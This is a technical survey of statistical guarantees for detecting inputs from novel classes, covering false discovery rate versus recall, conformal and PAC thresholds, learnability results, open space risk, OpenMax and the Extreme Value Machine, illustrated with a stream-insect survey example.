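# Statistical guarantees for detecting novel classes at deployment

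## What detectors of novel classes can promise

A classifier learns from labelled examples to assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Once deployed, it also receives inputs that belong to none of those classes. An ordinary classifier still assigns each of these to a known class, and may do so with high confidence. Novelty detection is the task of catching such inputs before the wrong label does harm. The literature also calls it open category detection, open-set recognition, outlier detection and out-of-distribution detection, with somewhat different emphases.

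Most published methods are supported only by benchmark scores. A smaller body of work proves guarantees about the detector, for example that it misses at most a certain share of novel inputs, or that at most a certain share of its alarms are false. A detector that meets one of these guarantees can still fall far short of the other.

Biologists judge the condition of a stream partly by the invertebrates that live on its bed. Collecting a sample takes minutes, but sorting and identifying the specimens can take days. *Automated processing and identification of benthic invertebrate samples* (Lytle, Martínez-Muñoz and colleagues, 2010) describes BugID, a system that handles and classifies specimens automatically. Users choose a threshold for rejecting specimens. A taxonomist can later identify the rejected ones, and new species can then be added to the training set.

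This survey was the motivating example for *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018). The training set contains only the species of interest, but a new sample from the stream also contains some percentage of other species. A classifier unaware of these other species counts them as known ones, which corrupts the survey's conclusions about the environment. Liu and colleagues wanted a system that raises an alarm for, say, 95% of the insects from the other species. A scientist would examine every alarm, so false alarms would take up the scientist's time.

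The task is hard because a new species may look like a known one. *CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on recognising insect species, points out that unknown local insects may share wing shapes, textures and colours with known ones, so a classifier can confidently mistake them for one particular known species.

### The error rates

An input is *nominal* if it comes from one of the training classes and *alien* otherwise. The *alien fraction*, α, is the share of deployment inputs that are alien. A detector gives each input an *anomaly score*, which is higher the less the input resembles the training data, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a *threshold*. In practice, the scores of nominal and alien inputs overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more alien inputs.

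*Recall* is the share of alien inputs that raise an alarm, and the *miss rate* is the share that do not. The *false alarm rate* is the share of nominal inputs that raise an alarm. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of alarms that are false, and its target level is written β. FDR is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, so a method with an FDR of 10% may still produce a batch in which 30% of the alarms are false. A batch without alarms counts as zero in this average.

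Suppose a survey yields 10,000 specimens, of which 100 are alien, so that α is 1%. Two detectors examine them.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 20 | 2,075 |
| Aliens among the alarms | 18 | 95 |
| False alarms | 2 | 1,980 |
| Recall | 18% | 95% |
| False alarm rate (of 9,900 nominal specimens) | 0.02% | 20% |
| Share of alarms that are false | 10% | 95% |
| Aliens left among the accepted specimens | 82 of 9,980 | 5 of 7,925 |

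Detector A would suit a taxonomist with limited time, since nine in ten of the specimens it flags are from novel classes. It does little for the survey, because it only reduces the share of accepted specimens from novel classes from 1% to 0.8%. Detector B leaves hardly any of these specimens in the count, but the taxonomist has to examine nearly 2,000 specimens that turn out to be from known classes.

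So a bound on either FDR or recall implies nothing about the other. For example, a detector that never raises an alarm has an FDR of zero, and one that always raises an alarm has perfect recall.

The alien fraction links the rates. If f is the false alarm rate and r the recall, then in a large batch the share of alarms that are false is close to

(1 − α)f / ((1 − α)f + αr).

Recall is measured only on alien inputs and the false alarm rate only on nominal ones, so a change in α alone affects neither. The share of alarms that are false, however, falls as α rises. If half of the 10,000 specimens were alien, Detector B, with the same recall and false alarm rate, would raise 5,750 alarms, and only 17% of them would be false. At an alien fraction of 1%, a detector with 95% recall needs a false alarm rate of about 0.1%, compared with Detector B's 20%, to bring the share of false alarms down to 10%.

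Which guarantee is most useful depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) argue for controlling FDR in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, using the example of a bank that flags unusual transactions. Someone must review each flagged transaction and perhaps call the customer, and a bound on FDR limits how much of that work is wasted. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022) argue in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, the journal version of their work, that missed alarms matter much more in safety-critical uses. They also observe that earlier research had controlled only the false alarm rate, because labelled nominal data are available but labelled aliens usually are not.

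### On average, or for the data at hand

Every such guarantee depends on a sample of data that may, by chance, be unrepresentative. There are two ways to deal with this risk.

A detector can set its alarm threshold using a *calibration set*, a set of nominal inputs held out from training, such as 99 specimens of known species. It scores all 99 and raises an alarm whenever a new specimen scores above the fifth-highest of them. If the new specimen is nominal, and ties are ignored, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so the chance that it lands in the top five and raises a false alarm is 5%. This holds regardless of how good the scores are or what shape their distribution has.

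The argument does require *exchangeability*, which means that the joint distribution of the random variables stays the same when their order is shuffled. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) explains that the condition is weaker than independence. For example, specimens drawn at random from a single tray without replacement are exchangeable, although each draw affects the next. Young larvae collected in spring are not exchangeable with older larvae of the same species collected in autumn, so the 5% guarantee would no longer hold if the first group were used for calibration and the second for the survey.

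Even when exchangeability holds, the 5% is a *marginal guarantee*, meaning an average over all the calibration sets one might have drawn. Any particular set of 99 specimens produces a threshold whose false alarm rate on future specimens may be higher or lower than 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the exact spread for prediction sets built from independent draws, and their result applies directly to alarms. In this example, the false alarm rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters 5 and 95, which has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. Roughly one calibration set in ten gives a false alarm rate above 8%, and one cannot tell from the 99 scores alone whether that has happened. With 999 calibration specimens, the standard deviation falls to about 0.7 points.

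Bates and colleagues object that a marginal guarantee means the method works on average across many researchers who start from different data, which is little reassurance to a single researcher who has only one data set.

The alternative is a *PAC guarantee*, short for "probably approximately correct". The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data used to set the detector. If δ is 5% and many researchers each draw their own data, then in the long run at least 95% of them will get a detector that meets the bound. This requires a more cautious threshold. To guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 5% in this sense, the owner of the 99 specimens must set the alarm at the second-highest score instead of the fifth-highest. The bound then holds for about 96% of calibration sets, compared with only 88% for the third-highest score. The average false alarm rate drops to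 2%, but the higher threshold also means that the detector catches fewer aliens.

Exchangeability is enough for marginal guarantees, but Angelopoulos and colleagues show that PAC guarantees also need independent draws. For a PAC guarantee, the quantiles of the calibration scores must approach their true values as the calibration set grows, and exchangeability alone does not ensure this.

The same distinction applies to recall. Liu and colleagues prove a PAC guarantee on recall with a threshold computed from two samples. The *clean sample* contains only nominal inputs, and the *mixture sample* is an unlabelled set of deployment inputs that contains both nominal inputs and inputs from novel classes.

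### Why a benchmark score promises nothing about a threshold

Papers on novelty detection almost always report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen alien gets a higher score than a randomly chosen nominal input, so random scores give 50% on average and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

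AUROC is a reasonable way to compare scoring functions, but it does not depend on a threshold. Detectors A and B could use the same scoring function, one with a high threshold and the other with a low one. They would then have the same AUROC, and the survey's owner could not tell from it whether to expect 82 missed aliens or 5.

It also depends on which aliens the benchmark contains. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested ODIN, a detector that computes its score from a neural network's class probabilities. The network was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They set one threshold, at which 5% of nominal images raised an alarm, and applied it to images from three other collections. ODIN missed 4.3% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, 11.4% of those from LSUN and 50.9%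 of those from SVHN. Its AUROC on SVHN was still 89.9%, even though it missed about half the images at this threshold. At the same false alarm rate, a second detector, SNGP, did worse on Tiny ImageNet than on SVHN, missing 14.1% and 5.0% of the images respectively.

A miss rate depends on both the detector and the population of aliens it faces, and the owner of a deployed system cannot choose that population. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues add that benchmarks often set a separate threshold for each collection of outliers, which no deployed system can do.

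On insect data too, a detector with a higher AUROC can have a higher error at a fixed threshold. Tan and colleagues compared detectors on specimens from Barro Colorado Island. The method they label Extended had a slightly higher AUROC than MixOE, 95.5% against 95.0%, but its error at a fixed threshold was 22.8%, against 17.9% for MixOE. Performance also depends on how close the unknown species are to the known ones. On their Central American data, NECO reached an AUROC of 95.5% for unknown insects that were not moths, but only 79.5% for unknown local species.

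The fixed-threshold error in that comparison, "FPR95", is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, but authors disagree about which class is positive. *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) treats nominal inputs as positive, so a "false positive" there is a miss, an alien that the system accepts. Liu and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of nominal inputs that raise an alarm. Detector B has an FPR95 of 20% under Liu and colleagues' convention. Under the other, FPR95 would be the miss rate at a different threshold, one that accepts 95% of nominal specimens, and it can't be calculated from the figures for Detector B. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found both conventions in widely used work, along with papers that specify neither. Tan and colleagues do not specify which convention they use.

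### What each guarantee assumes

A guarantee specifies which error rate is bounded, how to choose the threshold (or decide directly which inputs to flag), and the conditions under which the bound holds. It typically holds for any scoring function, but a bad one leads to a high rate of whichever error the guarantee doesn't bound. If the scores were pure noise, a threshold with 95% recall would flag about 9,500 of the 10,000 inputs in the batch to catch 95 aliens.

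| Guarantee | What it bounds | Assumes about nominal inputs | Assumes about alien inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate, from a calibration set | Share of nominal inputs that raise an alarm | Exchangeable with the calibration set; independent draws for a PAC bound | Nothing |
| FDR, from a calibration set | Expected share of alarms that are false | Same distribution as the calibration set | Nothing about what they look like |
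| False alarms in a stream | False alarms as inputs arrive one at a time | Future nominal inputs behave like the reference data | Usually nothing |
| Recall, from labelled aliens | Share of aliens missed | Nothing | Future aliens exchangeable with the labelled ones |
| Recall, from a clean and a mixture sample | Share of aliens missed, with probability at least 1 − δ | Independent draws from one distribution in both samples | Future aliens follow the distribution of those in the mixture sample; α, or an upper bound on it, is known |

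A guarantee on false alarms doesn't need to describe the aliens, because it doesn't cover how many of them are caught. A guarantee on recall has to specify which aliens it covers. Liu and colleagues' guarantee requires that aliens come from a well-defined, fixed distribution. They consider this appropriate for the insect survey, where the species in a stream do not respond to the detector, but not against an adversary. A fraudster who learns which transactions raise alarms will change the next ones, so recall computed from last month's fraud will no longer apply to the current fraud.

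## Why data from known classes cannot bound misses

Every detector accepts some inputs and raises an alarm for the rest. If all the aliens fall among the inputs it accepts, it misses every one. A clean sample cannot reveal this, because it contains only known species, whose features do not depend on which other species live in the stream. The taxonomist would collect the same training specimens and build the same detector whether the unknown species looked nothing like the known ones or exactly like them.

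Even a fixed alien population can be almost as bad as the one in this argument, which is picked to suit the detector. The fixed case applies to insects, which do not respond to detectors as an adversary would. Suppose the unknown species has the same distribution of measured features as the known ones. The detector then flags aliens at the same rate as nominal inputs, so its recall equals its false alarm rate. If that rate is 5%, it misses 95% of the aliens. So no method that uses only clean data can guarantee a recall above its own false alarm rate, which raising alarms at random would also achieve, unless it assumes something about the aliens.

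Something similar happens with real scoring functions. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports results for a variational autoencoder, a neural network that estimates how likely an image is under the training distribution, with Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of clothing, as the nominal data. Scoring images by their estimated unlikelihood gave an AUROC of 99.8% on photographs of house numbers but only 16.5% on handwritten digits, which means the network usually rated a digit as more typical of the training data than an item of clothing. Correcting the score for image complexity raised the AUROC on digits to 93.2% but lowered it on random noise from 100% to 49.0%. The paper's own method scored at least 88.7% on all eight collections of aliens. Tests on aliens were needed to show which kinds each score detected poorly.

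### When is detection learnable?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, turned the question into one of learning theory, extending a conference paper of 2022. They call a nominal distribution mixed with an alien distribution a *domain*. The designer knows a set of possible domains but not which of them is the real one. An algorithm receives n nominal inputs and picks a detector from a fixed class, such as all neural networks of a certain shape. Leaving aside confusions between known classes, the *risk* of a detector is the share of deployment inputs it gets wrong:

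risk = (1 − α) × false alarm rate + α × miss rate.

Detection is *learnable* if some algorithm's expected risk approaches that of the best detector in the class as n grows, at a rate that holds for every domain in the set. Fang and colleagues mostly require this for every value of α, because the designer does not know α either.

They prove that learnability requires a *linear condition*. For every domain and every α, the lowest achievable risk must equal

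(1 − α) × (lowest achievable false alarm rate) + α × (lowest achievable miss rate).

The class must contain detectors that simultaneously come arbitrarily close to the best result on nominal inputs and the best result on aliens. If the set contains only one pair of nominal and alien distributions, mixed in any proportion, this condition is also sufficient.

The condition fails when the two kinds of input overlap. Suppose the body lengths of a known and an unknown species are both uniform between 4 and 6 mm. Accepting everything gives no false alarms, and rejecting everything gives no misses, so the formula above is zero. But a detector that accepts a share p of these lengths has a risk of (1 − α)(1 − p) + αp, which is at least the smaller of α and 1 − α. The best choice is to accept everything when α is below one half and reject everything when it is above, but a clean sample contains no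 information about α.

Detection is therefore not learnable over the set of all domains for any hypothesis class that can divide inputs into nominal and alien in more than one way. Fang and colleagues prove similar impossibility results for AUROC, so dropping the threshold does not avoid the problem.

### Separate species are still not enough

No detector can tell apart two species with identical measurements, but detection can also fail when the species' measurements never overlap. The *support* of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs it can produce. Fang and colleagues show that detection is not learnable, even with disjoint supports, if the class of detectors has a finite VC dimension, for every input the class contains a detector that rejects it, and there is no limit on how many inputs a detector can accept. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can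 label in every possible way. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension is what makes learning possible.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) asked whether this pessimism came from too strict a definition of learnability. They distinguish two kinds. Under *uniform* learnability, a single sample size, set by the desired error and confidence, is enough for every domain. Under *non-uniform* learnability, the algorithm may draw as many nominal inputs as the distribution requires, and that number can't be known in advance. It must still eventually stop and return a detector that meets the same error and confidence.

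Even this relaxation does not make detection possible when disjoint supports are the only assumption. An example with body lengths shows how the proof works. Suppose known specimens are uniform between 4 and 5 mm, and the algorithm receives 1,000 of them. Suppose also that we take a tiny interval of lengths containing one in 100,000 known specimens, move those specimens to some distant length, and place all the aliens at a single point inside the vacated interval, so that the supports are disjoint. The 1,000 specimens had only about a 1% chance of including any from that interval, so in about 99% of cases the algorithm receives exactly the data it would have received without the change. Because the interval could be anywhere between 4 and 5 mm, a detector that catches the aliens wherever they are would have to reject nearly every known specimen.

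Suppose an algorithm keeps its expected risk at or below λ on all such domains. Misses contribute α times the probability of accepting the aliens' length, so the algorithm can accept any given length with probability at most about λ/α. On average, it therefore accepts at most a fraction λ/α of known specimens, and false alarms add at least (1 − α)(1 − λ/α) to the risk. That contribution cannot exceed λ, so λ ≥ α(1 − α). When 1% of specimens are alien, the bound is 0.99%. A detector that never raises an alarm has a risk of 1%, so the guaranteed risk could be only slightly lower than with no detector.

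Fang and colleagues find that disjoint supports suffice when the set of possible inputs is finite and the class of detectors is rich enough. For fully connected neural networks, and for common scores computed from their outputs, a suitable architecture exists if and only if the input space is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition. But Garov and Chaudhuri's version of the "no free lunch" theorem implies that an algorithm with N training inputs, facing 3N possible ones, has an expected risk of at least the smaller of α and (1 − α)/2 on some domain. There are about 10^7,398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels at 256 levels per channel, far more than three times the size of any training set, so the finite case gives no practical guarantee for images.

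### Accepting only what must be nominal

Positive results need stronger assumptions, and Garov and Chaudhuri describe a general way of using them, the *Maximal Zero OOD Risk Procedure*. Given a clean sample, the procedure accepts an input only if it lies outside the alien support in every domain that could have produced the sample. If the assumptions hold, it never misses an alien, so all its errors are false alarms. The remaining question is whether these become rare as the sample grows.

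Take three known specimens with lengths of 4.0, 4.3 and 6.0 mm. What the procedure accepts depends on the assumption:

- If the supports are merely disjoint, an alien could have any length except these three. The procedure accepts only exact matches, and nearly every new specimen raises an alarm.
- If aliens differ from all possible nominal specimens by more than 0.5 mm, everything within 0.5 mm of a known specimen is safe. The procedure accepts lengths from 3.5 to 4.8 mm and from 5.5 to 6.5 mm. A specimen of 5.2 mm raises an alarm, although it may well belong to a known species.
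- If the known species occupy an unbroken range of lengths with no aliens inside it, everything from 4.0 to 6.0 mm is safe, however close the aliens come to either end.

With a gap larger than some known distance τ, as in the 0.5 mm case, detection is non-uniformly learnable. It is not uniformly learnable in general, because nominal inputs might form any number of widely separated clusters, and no fixed sample size is sure to find most of them. If the nominal support also has a diameter below a known R, detection becomes uniformly learnable. The proof divides the space into M small cubes, fewer than (2R√d/τ)^d of them for inputs with d measurements, each small enough that one specimen makes the whole cube safe. To get a false alarm rate of at most ε with probability 1 − δ,

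N = (M/ε) × log(M/δ)

specimens are enough. With a range of 10 mm, a gap of 0.5 mm and both ε and δ at 5%, M is 40 and N is about 5,350. With ten measurements per specimen and the same ratio of R to τ, the formula gives roughly 10^24. This is a worst-case figure, and data that occupy only a small part of the space need fewer specimens, but it shows how little the theorem promises for images.

A fixed gap is implausible for closely related species, whose measurements may come arbitrarily close. Garov and Chaudhuri replace it with a limit on how fast a density can change. A density f is *Hölder continuous* with constants C and γ if

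|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C|x − y|^γ

for all x and y. Together with disjoint supports, this forces the density to thin out near the border. If the alien density satisfies it, a small enough region around each nominal specimen contains few aliens, so the algorithm can accept those regions. If the nominal density satisfies it, few nominal inputs lie close to any alien, so the algorithm can estimate the density and accept only the regions where it is high. In both cases, detection is non-uniformly learnable when C and γ are known in advance, and uniformly learnable when the nominal support is also bounded by a known R.

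Disjointness is still a demanding requirement. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that standard distributions such as the Gaussian meet the smoothness condition, but a Gaussian's support is the whole space, so no alien distribution can be disjoint from it.

The unbroken range works well for a single measurement. With 99 specimens, a new nominal specimen falls outside their range only 2% of the time on average. In two or more dimensions, the corresponding assumption is that the support is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and the procedure accepts the convex hull of the sample. This procedure fails badly when nearly all nominal inputs lie on the rim of a disc, because the hull of any finite sample excludes almost all of them. Requiring the nominal distribution to have a density rules out that case and makes detection non-uniformly learnable, but not uniformly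 learnable.

In another result, Fang and colleagues assume that an even mixture of nominal inputs and aliens has a density between 1/b and b everywhere in a space of finite volume. Aliens must then fill any space the nominal inputs leave empty and cannot concentrate in one small region. Under this assumption, detection is learnable if the class of detectors contains a perfect detector for every domain and is not too complex.

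### How much of this can data confirm?

| Assumption | Learnable from nominal data? | What a clean sample can show about it |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports only | No | Nothing |
| Gap larger than a known τ | Non-uniformly; uniformly if the nominal support is bounded by a known R | Nothing about the gap |
| Disjoint supports, smooth alien density | Same as for a gap | Nothing about the alien density |
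| Disjoint supports, smooth nominal density | Same as for a gap | Can contradict the constants, cannot confirm them |
| Disjoint supports, convex nominal support with a density | Non-uniformly only, in two or more dimensions | An empty patch may be a real hole or just a sparse area |

All of these assumptions concern where aliens lie, and a clean sample provides no information about that. The owner of the insect survey could measure every known specimen in the stream and still not know whether the nearest unknown species differs by 0.5 mm or by nothing. The theorems take τ, C and γ as given, so the detector's zero or near-zero miss rate is only as reliable as those numbers. A single alien specimen closer than τ to a known one would refute the assumed gap, but finding many distant aliens would not establish it for species nobody has observed yet.

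The bound on the nominal support is easier to handle. Two specimens further apart than R disprove it. No finite sample can prove it, but a sample can show that most nominal inputs lie within a certain distance of one specimen. Garov and Chaudhuri use this in one of their non-uniform algorithms. For ε and δ of 5%, about 150 specimens are enough to find a ball that, with probability at least 97.5%, contains at least 97.5% of nominal inputs. The algorithm treats everything outside the ball as alien.

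Garov and Chaudhuri offer two hypotheses for why practical detectors succeed despite these results. The first is that popular benchmarks may tend to provide the geometric separation between nominal inputs and aliens that many practical methods rely on, either in the images themselves or in the features that a trained network computes from them. The second is that the theory is too harsh because it judges an algorithm by its worst domain, while nobody chooses benchmark data to defeat a particular detector. They concede that their results still don't fully explain the practical success across different applications.

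This seems a plausible account of why detectors do well on benchmarks, but it gives the owner of a deployed system little to rely on. If performance depends on separation, one would expect the lower AUROC that Tan and colleagues found for unknown local species. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) found that detectors at the time came close to random guessing on realistic high-dimensional images. Detectors have improved since, but *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still describes a trade-off between detecting aliens near the training data and detecting distant ones. Fang and colleagues consider it an open question when near aliens can be detected at all. An average-case guarantee would need a distribution over the alien populations a system might meet, and clean data do not supply that either.

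### Four ways out

One option is to restrict where aliens can lie, as the positive theorems above do. Methods that limit *open space risk*, the risk of accepting inputs far from all training data, rely on a milder restriction. They protect against distant aliens but not against those that resemble known classes.

Another way to bound misses is to observe unlabelled deployment data. If one specimen in ten belongs to an unknown species 5 mm long, the deployment sample will contain more 5 mm specimens than the clean sample predicts, even if the detector accepts every one of them. The acceptance-region argument no longer applies, because changing the aliens now changes the data. Liu and colleagues use this to prove a PAC guarantee on recall. The excess determines the alien fraction only if the alien distribution is irreducible, meaning that it is not itself a mixture that includes the nominal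 distribution.

With labelled examples of aliens, the owner can measure the miss rate directly. Fang and colleagues report that detectors trained with such examples perform much better than detectors trained without them, but they call it a strong assumption that such examples are available. A species that arrives next year may also be unlike the labelled ones.

The remaining option is to bound false alarms instead of misses. This needs no assumption about what aliens look like, but it leaves the number of accepted aliens unknown.

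## Open space risk and extreme value models

A clean sample shows where the known classes are, though not where aliens lie. One family of methods uses the locations of the known classes to limit where a classifier may accept inputs, so that anything far from all the training data raises an alarm. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) formalised this idea as *open space risk*.

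Open space is the region far from any known data. For a classifier that recognises a single class, take a ball large enough to contain both the training examples of that class and the open space around them. Then

open space risk = (volume of open space the classifier accepts) / (total volume it accepts).

If a classifier accepts 10 mm² of the plane of body length and width, and 2 mm² of that is far from any training specimen, its open space risk is 20%. The formula does not use the alien distribution. Scheirer and colleagues justify using volume by the principle of indifference, which treats every label as equally likely far from the data because there is no reason to prefer one.

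A classifier could keep this risk low by accepting almost nothing, so they minimise

open space risk + c × training error,

where the constant c sets the balance between the two. The user can also impose a hard limit on training errors.

A linear classifier does very badly by this measure, because it accepts everything on one side of a plane. In their example, a plane that separates dogs from birds and frogs also labels a raccoon as a dog, since nothing limits how far the dog side extends. Suppose the training data fill a ball of radius r, and a larger ball of radius R has the same centre. If the plane passes through the centre, the share of accepted volume outside the inner ball is

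1 − (r/R)^d

for inputs with d measurements. With two measurements and R ten times r, this is 99%, and it approaches 100% as R grows.

Scheirer and colleagues proposed the *1-vs-set machine*, which adds a second, parallel plane and accepts only the slab between the two. The slab is far smaller than a half-space but still unbounded. As the outer ball grows, the slab's share of the whole ball goes to zero, and they state that its risk does too. But they define risk as a share of the accepted volume. With inner radius r, outer radius R and d measurements, the part of that volume outside the inner ball is about 1 − (r/R)^(d−1), which approaches 100% as R grows if there are two or more measurements.

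*Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Jain and Boult, 2014) introduced a stronger requirement, the *compact abating probability* model, in which the probability of class membership decreases as an input moves away from the known data into open space. If this probability falls below the acceptance threshold everywhere farther than ρ from the training points, the accepted region lies within balls of radius ρ around those points and has finite volume. The paper's *Weibull-calibrated SVM* applies this model to support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that separate classes by the widest possible margin. It uses two SVMs per class, one trained on that class alone and one trained to separate it from the other known classes, and converts their scores into probabilities with Weibull curves.

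### Why a Weibull curve?

How far a class extends depends on its few most extreme members, and extreme value theory describes how such values behave. Its basic result is the Fisher–Tippett theorem. Draw n independent values from one distribution and keep the largest. If the distribution of this maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles down to a non-degenerate limit as n grows, that limit belongs to the Gumbel, Fréchet or reversed Weibull family. *EAGLE* (2026), a paper on industrial anomaly detection, gives a single formula for all three:

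G(x) = exp(−(1 + γx)^(−1/γ)).

A positive γ gives the heavy-tailed Fréchet family, a negative γ gives the reversed Weibull, which has a finite upper limit, and the Gumbel is the limiting case as γ approaches zero. Reversing the sign turns maxima into minima and the reversed Weibull into the ordinary Weibull distribution, under which the probability of a value at or below d is

F(d) = 1 − exp(−(d/s)^k),

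with a scale s and a shape k.

A second result, the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, concerns the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold. For most continuous distributions, the distribution of these excesses approaches a generalised Pareto distribution as the threshold rises. *Web Scale on a Budget* (2026) compares using the theorem to estimating an unobserved 100-year flood from the recorded heights of smaller floods.

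*The Extreme Value Machine* (Rudd, Jain and colleagues, 2015) uses the first theorem to argue that the smallest distances between a training point and other classes must follow a Weibull distribution, because distances cannot be negative. But as *Web Scale on a Budget* points out, a distribution with bounded support can also lead to the Gumbel family. In addition, the first theorem describes the smallest value in each of many samples, whereas Rudd and colleagues fit many small values from one sample, which is closer to the situation in the second theorem.

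A Weibull curve may still fit well in practice. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) examined the highest cosine similarities produced by a frozen encoder and found a Weibull-type tail with a shape parameter of −0.39, while the Gumbel fitted poorly. *PRIVET* (2025), a method for detecting generated data that lie too close to the training data, fits both families to nearest-neighbour distances and keeps the better one. It uses the distances between the 0.1% and 1% quantiles for a collection of faces, and between the 1% and 20% quantiles for human genomes. So the theory suggests a shape for the curve, but the fit needs to be checked on each data set.

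### OpenMax

A neural network classifier usually ends with softmax, which turns one score per known class into probabilities that sum to 1. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) replaced softmax with *OpenMax*, which adds an "unknown" class. They call the list of scores before softmax the *activation vector*.

Calibration uses only training data:

1. For each class, average the activation vectors of the training examples that the network classifies correctly.
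2. Measure the distance from each of these examples to the average.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances. The number of distances used is the *tail size*. Bendale and Boult used 20 per class on ImageNet, a photograph collection with about 1,000 to 1,300 training images in each class.

OpenMax then processes a new input as follows:

1. Rank the classes by activation and select the top K. Bendale and Boult used ten.
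2. For the class in place i, find the distance d from the input to the class average, and multiply the activation by 1 − ((K − i)/K) × F(d), using that class's fitted curve.
3. Add up all the activation removed in this way and assign it to the unknown class.
4. Apply softmax to the revised scores, including the one for the unknown class. Reject the input if the unknown class has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

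Step 2 follows the paper's prose description. The formula in the paper's algorithm uses exp(−(d/s)^k) instead of F(d), which would penalise inputs close to the class average rather than distant ones.

Suppose a network is trained to classify three insect species, A, B and C. Correctly classified specimens of A have average activations of 9 for A, 5 for B and 1 for C, with B higher than C because A and B look somewhat alike. The curve for A has a scale of 4, a shape of 4 and no shift, and K is 3. Two new specimens belong to none of the three species, and both are so far from the averages for B and C that F is practically 1 for those species.

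| | Unrelated insect | Close relative of A |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for A, B, C | 9, 1, 5 | 8.5, 4, 2 |
| Softmax probability of A | 98.2% | 98.8% |
| Distance from A's average | 5.66 | 1.5 |
| F for species A | 0.982 | 0.020 |
| Revised activations for A, B, C | 3.1, 1.0, 3.3 | 8.4, 2.7, 2.0 |
| Activation for unknown | 7.6 | 1.4 |
| OpenMax result | Unknown (97%) | Species A (99.4%) |

Softmax misclassifies both the unrelated insect and the close relative with high confidence. OpenMax rejects the unrelated insect because its pattern of activations is unusual for A, resembling C more than B. The close relative has nearly the usual pattern, so OpenMax accepts it with even higher confidence than softmax does.

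Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early deep network for images. They used 50,000 images from known classes, 15,000 from unknown classes and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are synthetic patterns that people cannot recognise but networks classify with near certainty. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold. Its F-measure, which combines precision and recall for the known classes, was 0.595, compared with 0.407 for a 1-vs-set machine using the same network's scores. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that OpenMax is unlikely to reject unknown classes that are fine-grained variants of known ones.

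### The Extreme Value Machine

The *Extreme Value Machine* (EVM) of Rudd and colleagues fits the distances between classes, whereas OpenMax fits the distances within a class. For each training point, the EVM takes half the distance to each of the nearest points from other classes and fits a Weibull distribution with scale s and shape k to these half-distances. The probability that a new input at distance d belongs with that point is exp(−(d/s)^k). The score for a class is the highest probability among its points, or an average of the highest few. If the best class scores below a threshold p, the EVM labels the input unknown.

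Many points in a class cover nearly the same region, so the EVM discards those that another point covers with probability at least 0.5. The points it keeps are its *extreme vectors*. In the first stage of an ImageNet experiment, it kept 16,309 of 64,817 points.

Each point accepts inputs up to a distance of

s × (ln(1/p))^(1/k).

Suppose a known specimen is 5 mm long and its nearest neighbours from other species are 7 to 8 mm long, so the half-distances are between 1 and 1.5 mm. If the fitted scale is 1.3 mm, the shape is 5 and p is 0.5, the model fitted to this specimen accepts lengths within 1.2 mm of the specimen's, and a new species 5.5 mm long goes undetected. If the other species were ten times as far away, the scale would be 13 mm and the model would accept every length up to 17 mm, even though the specimen's own species had not changed.

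So the size of the accepted region depends on which other classes are in the training set. It also depends on the factor of one half, which *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* (2017) made an adjustable parameter.

Rudd and colleagues first tested the EVM on measurements of printed letters, with 15 letters known and up to 11 unknown. The EVM performed about as well as the Weibull-calibrated SVM while storing far fewer points. On ImageNet, it clearly outperformed Nearest Non-Outlier, an earlier method that thresholds the distance to the nearest class average.

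### A finite region does not bound the miss rate

The volume of the accepted region limits the miss rate only if aliens cannot concentrate there. If the alien density never exceeds b, then

miss rate ≤ b × accepted volume.

Suppose a detector accepts 4 mm² of the plane of length and width. It misses 1% of aliens if they are spread evenly over 400 mm² that includes this region, but all of them if they all resemble known species closely enough to fall inside it. The open space risk is the same in both cases, and it excludes accepted space close to the training data, where closely related species are most likely to fall. The principle of indifference in effect assumes that aliens are spread evenly. Like the density condition of Fang and colleagues, this is an assumption about aliens that a clean sample cannot confirm.

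The Weibull fit does not close this gap. OpenMax's curve describes distances among known specimens, so at best it predicts the false alarm rate. With a tail of 20 specimens out of 1,000, a rule that rejects a specimen when F exceeds 0.98 should reject about 2% of the most distant 2%, or 0.04% of known specimens. This estimate is probably too low. The network trained on these specimens and the fit leaves out those it misclassifies, so new specimens will tend to lie further from the average. A held-out calibration set avoids both problems and needs no assumption about the shape of the tail. With 1,000 specimens, however, it cannot establish a false alarm rate as low as 0.04%, and extrapolating to such rates is the main attraction of extreme value theory.

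The EVM's curves do not even predict the false alarm rate, because they do not use distances between examples of the same class. Rudd and colleagues note that a point's accepted region need not include any other training examples of its class.

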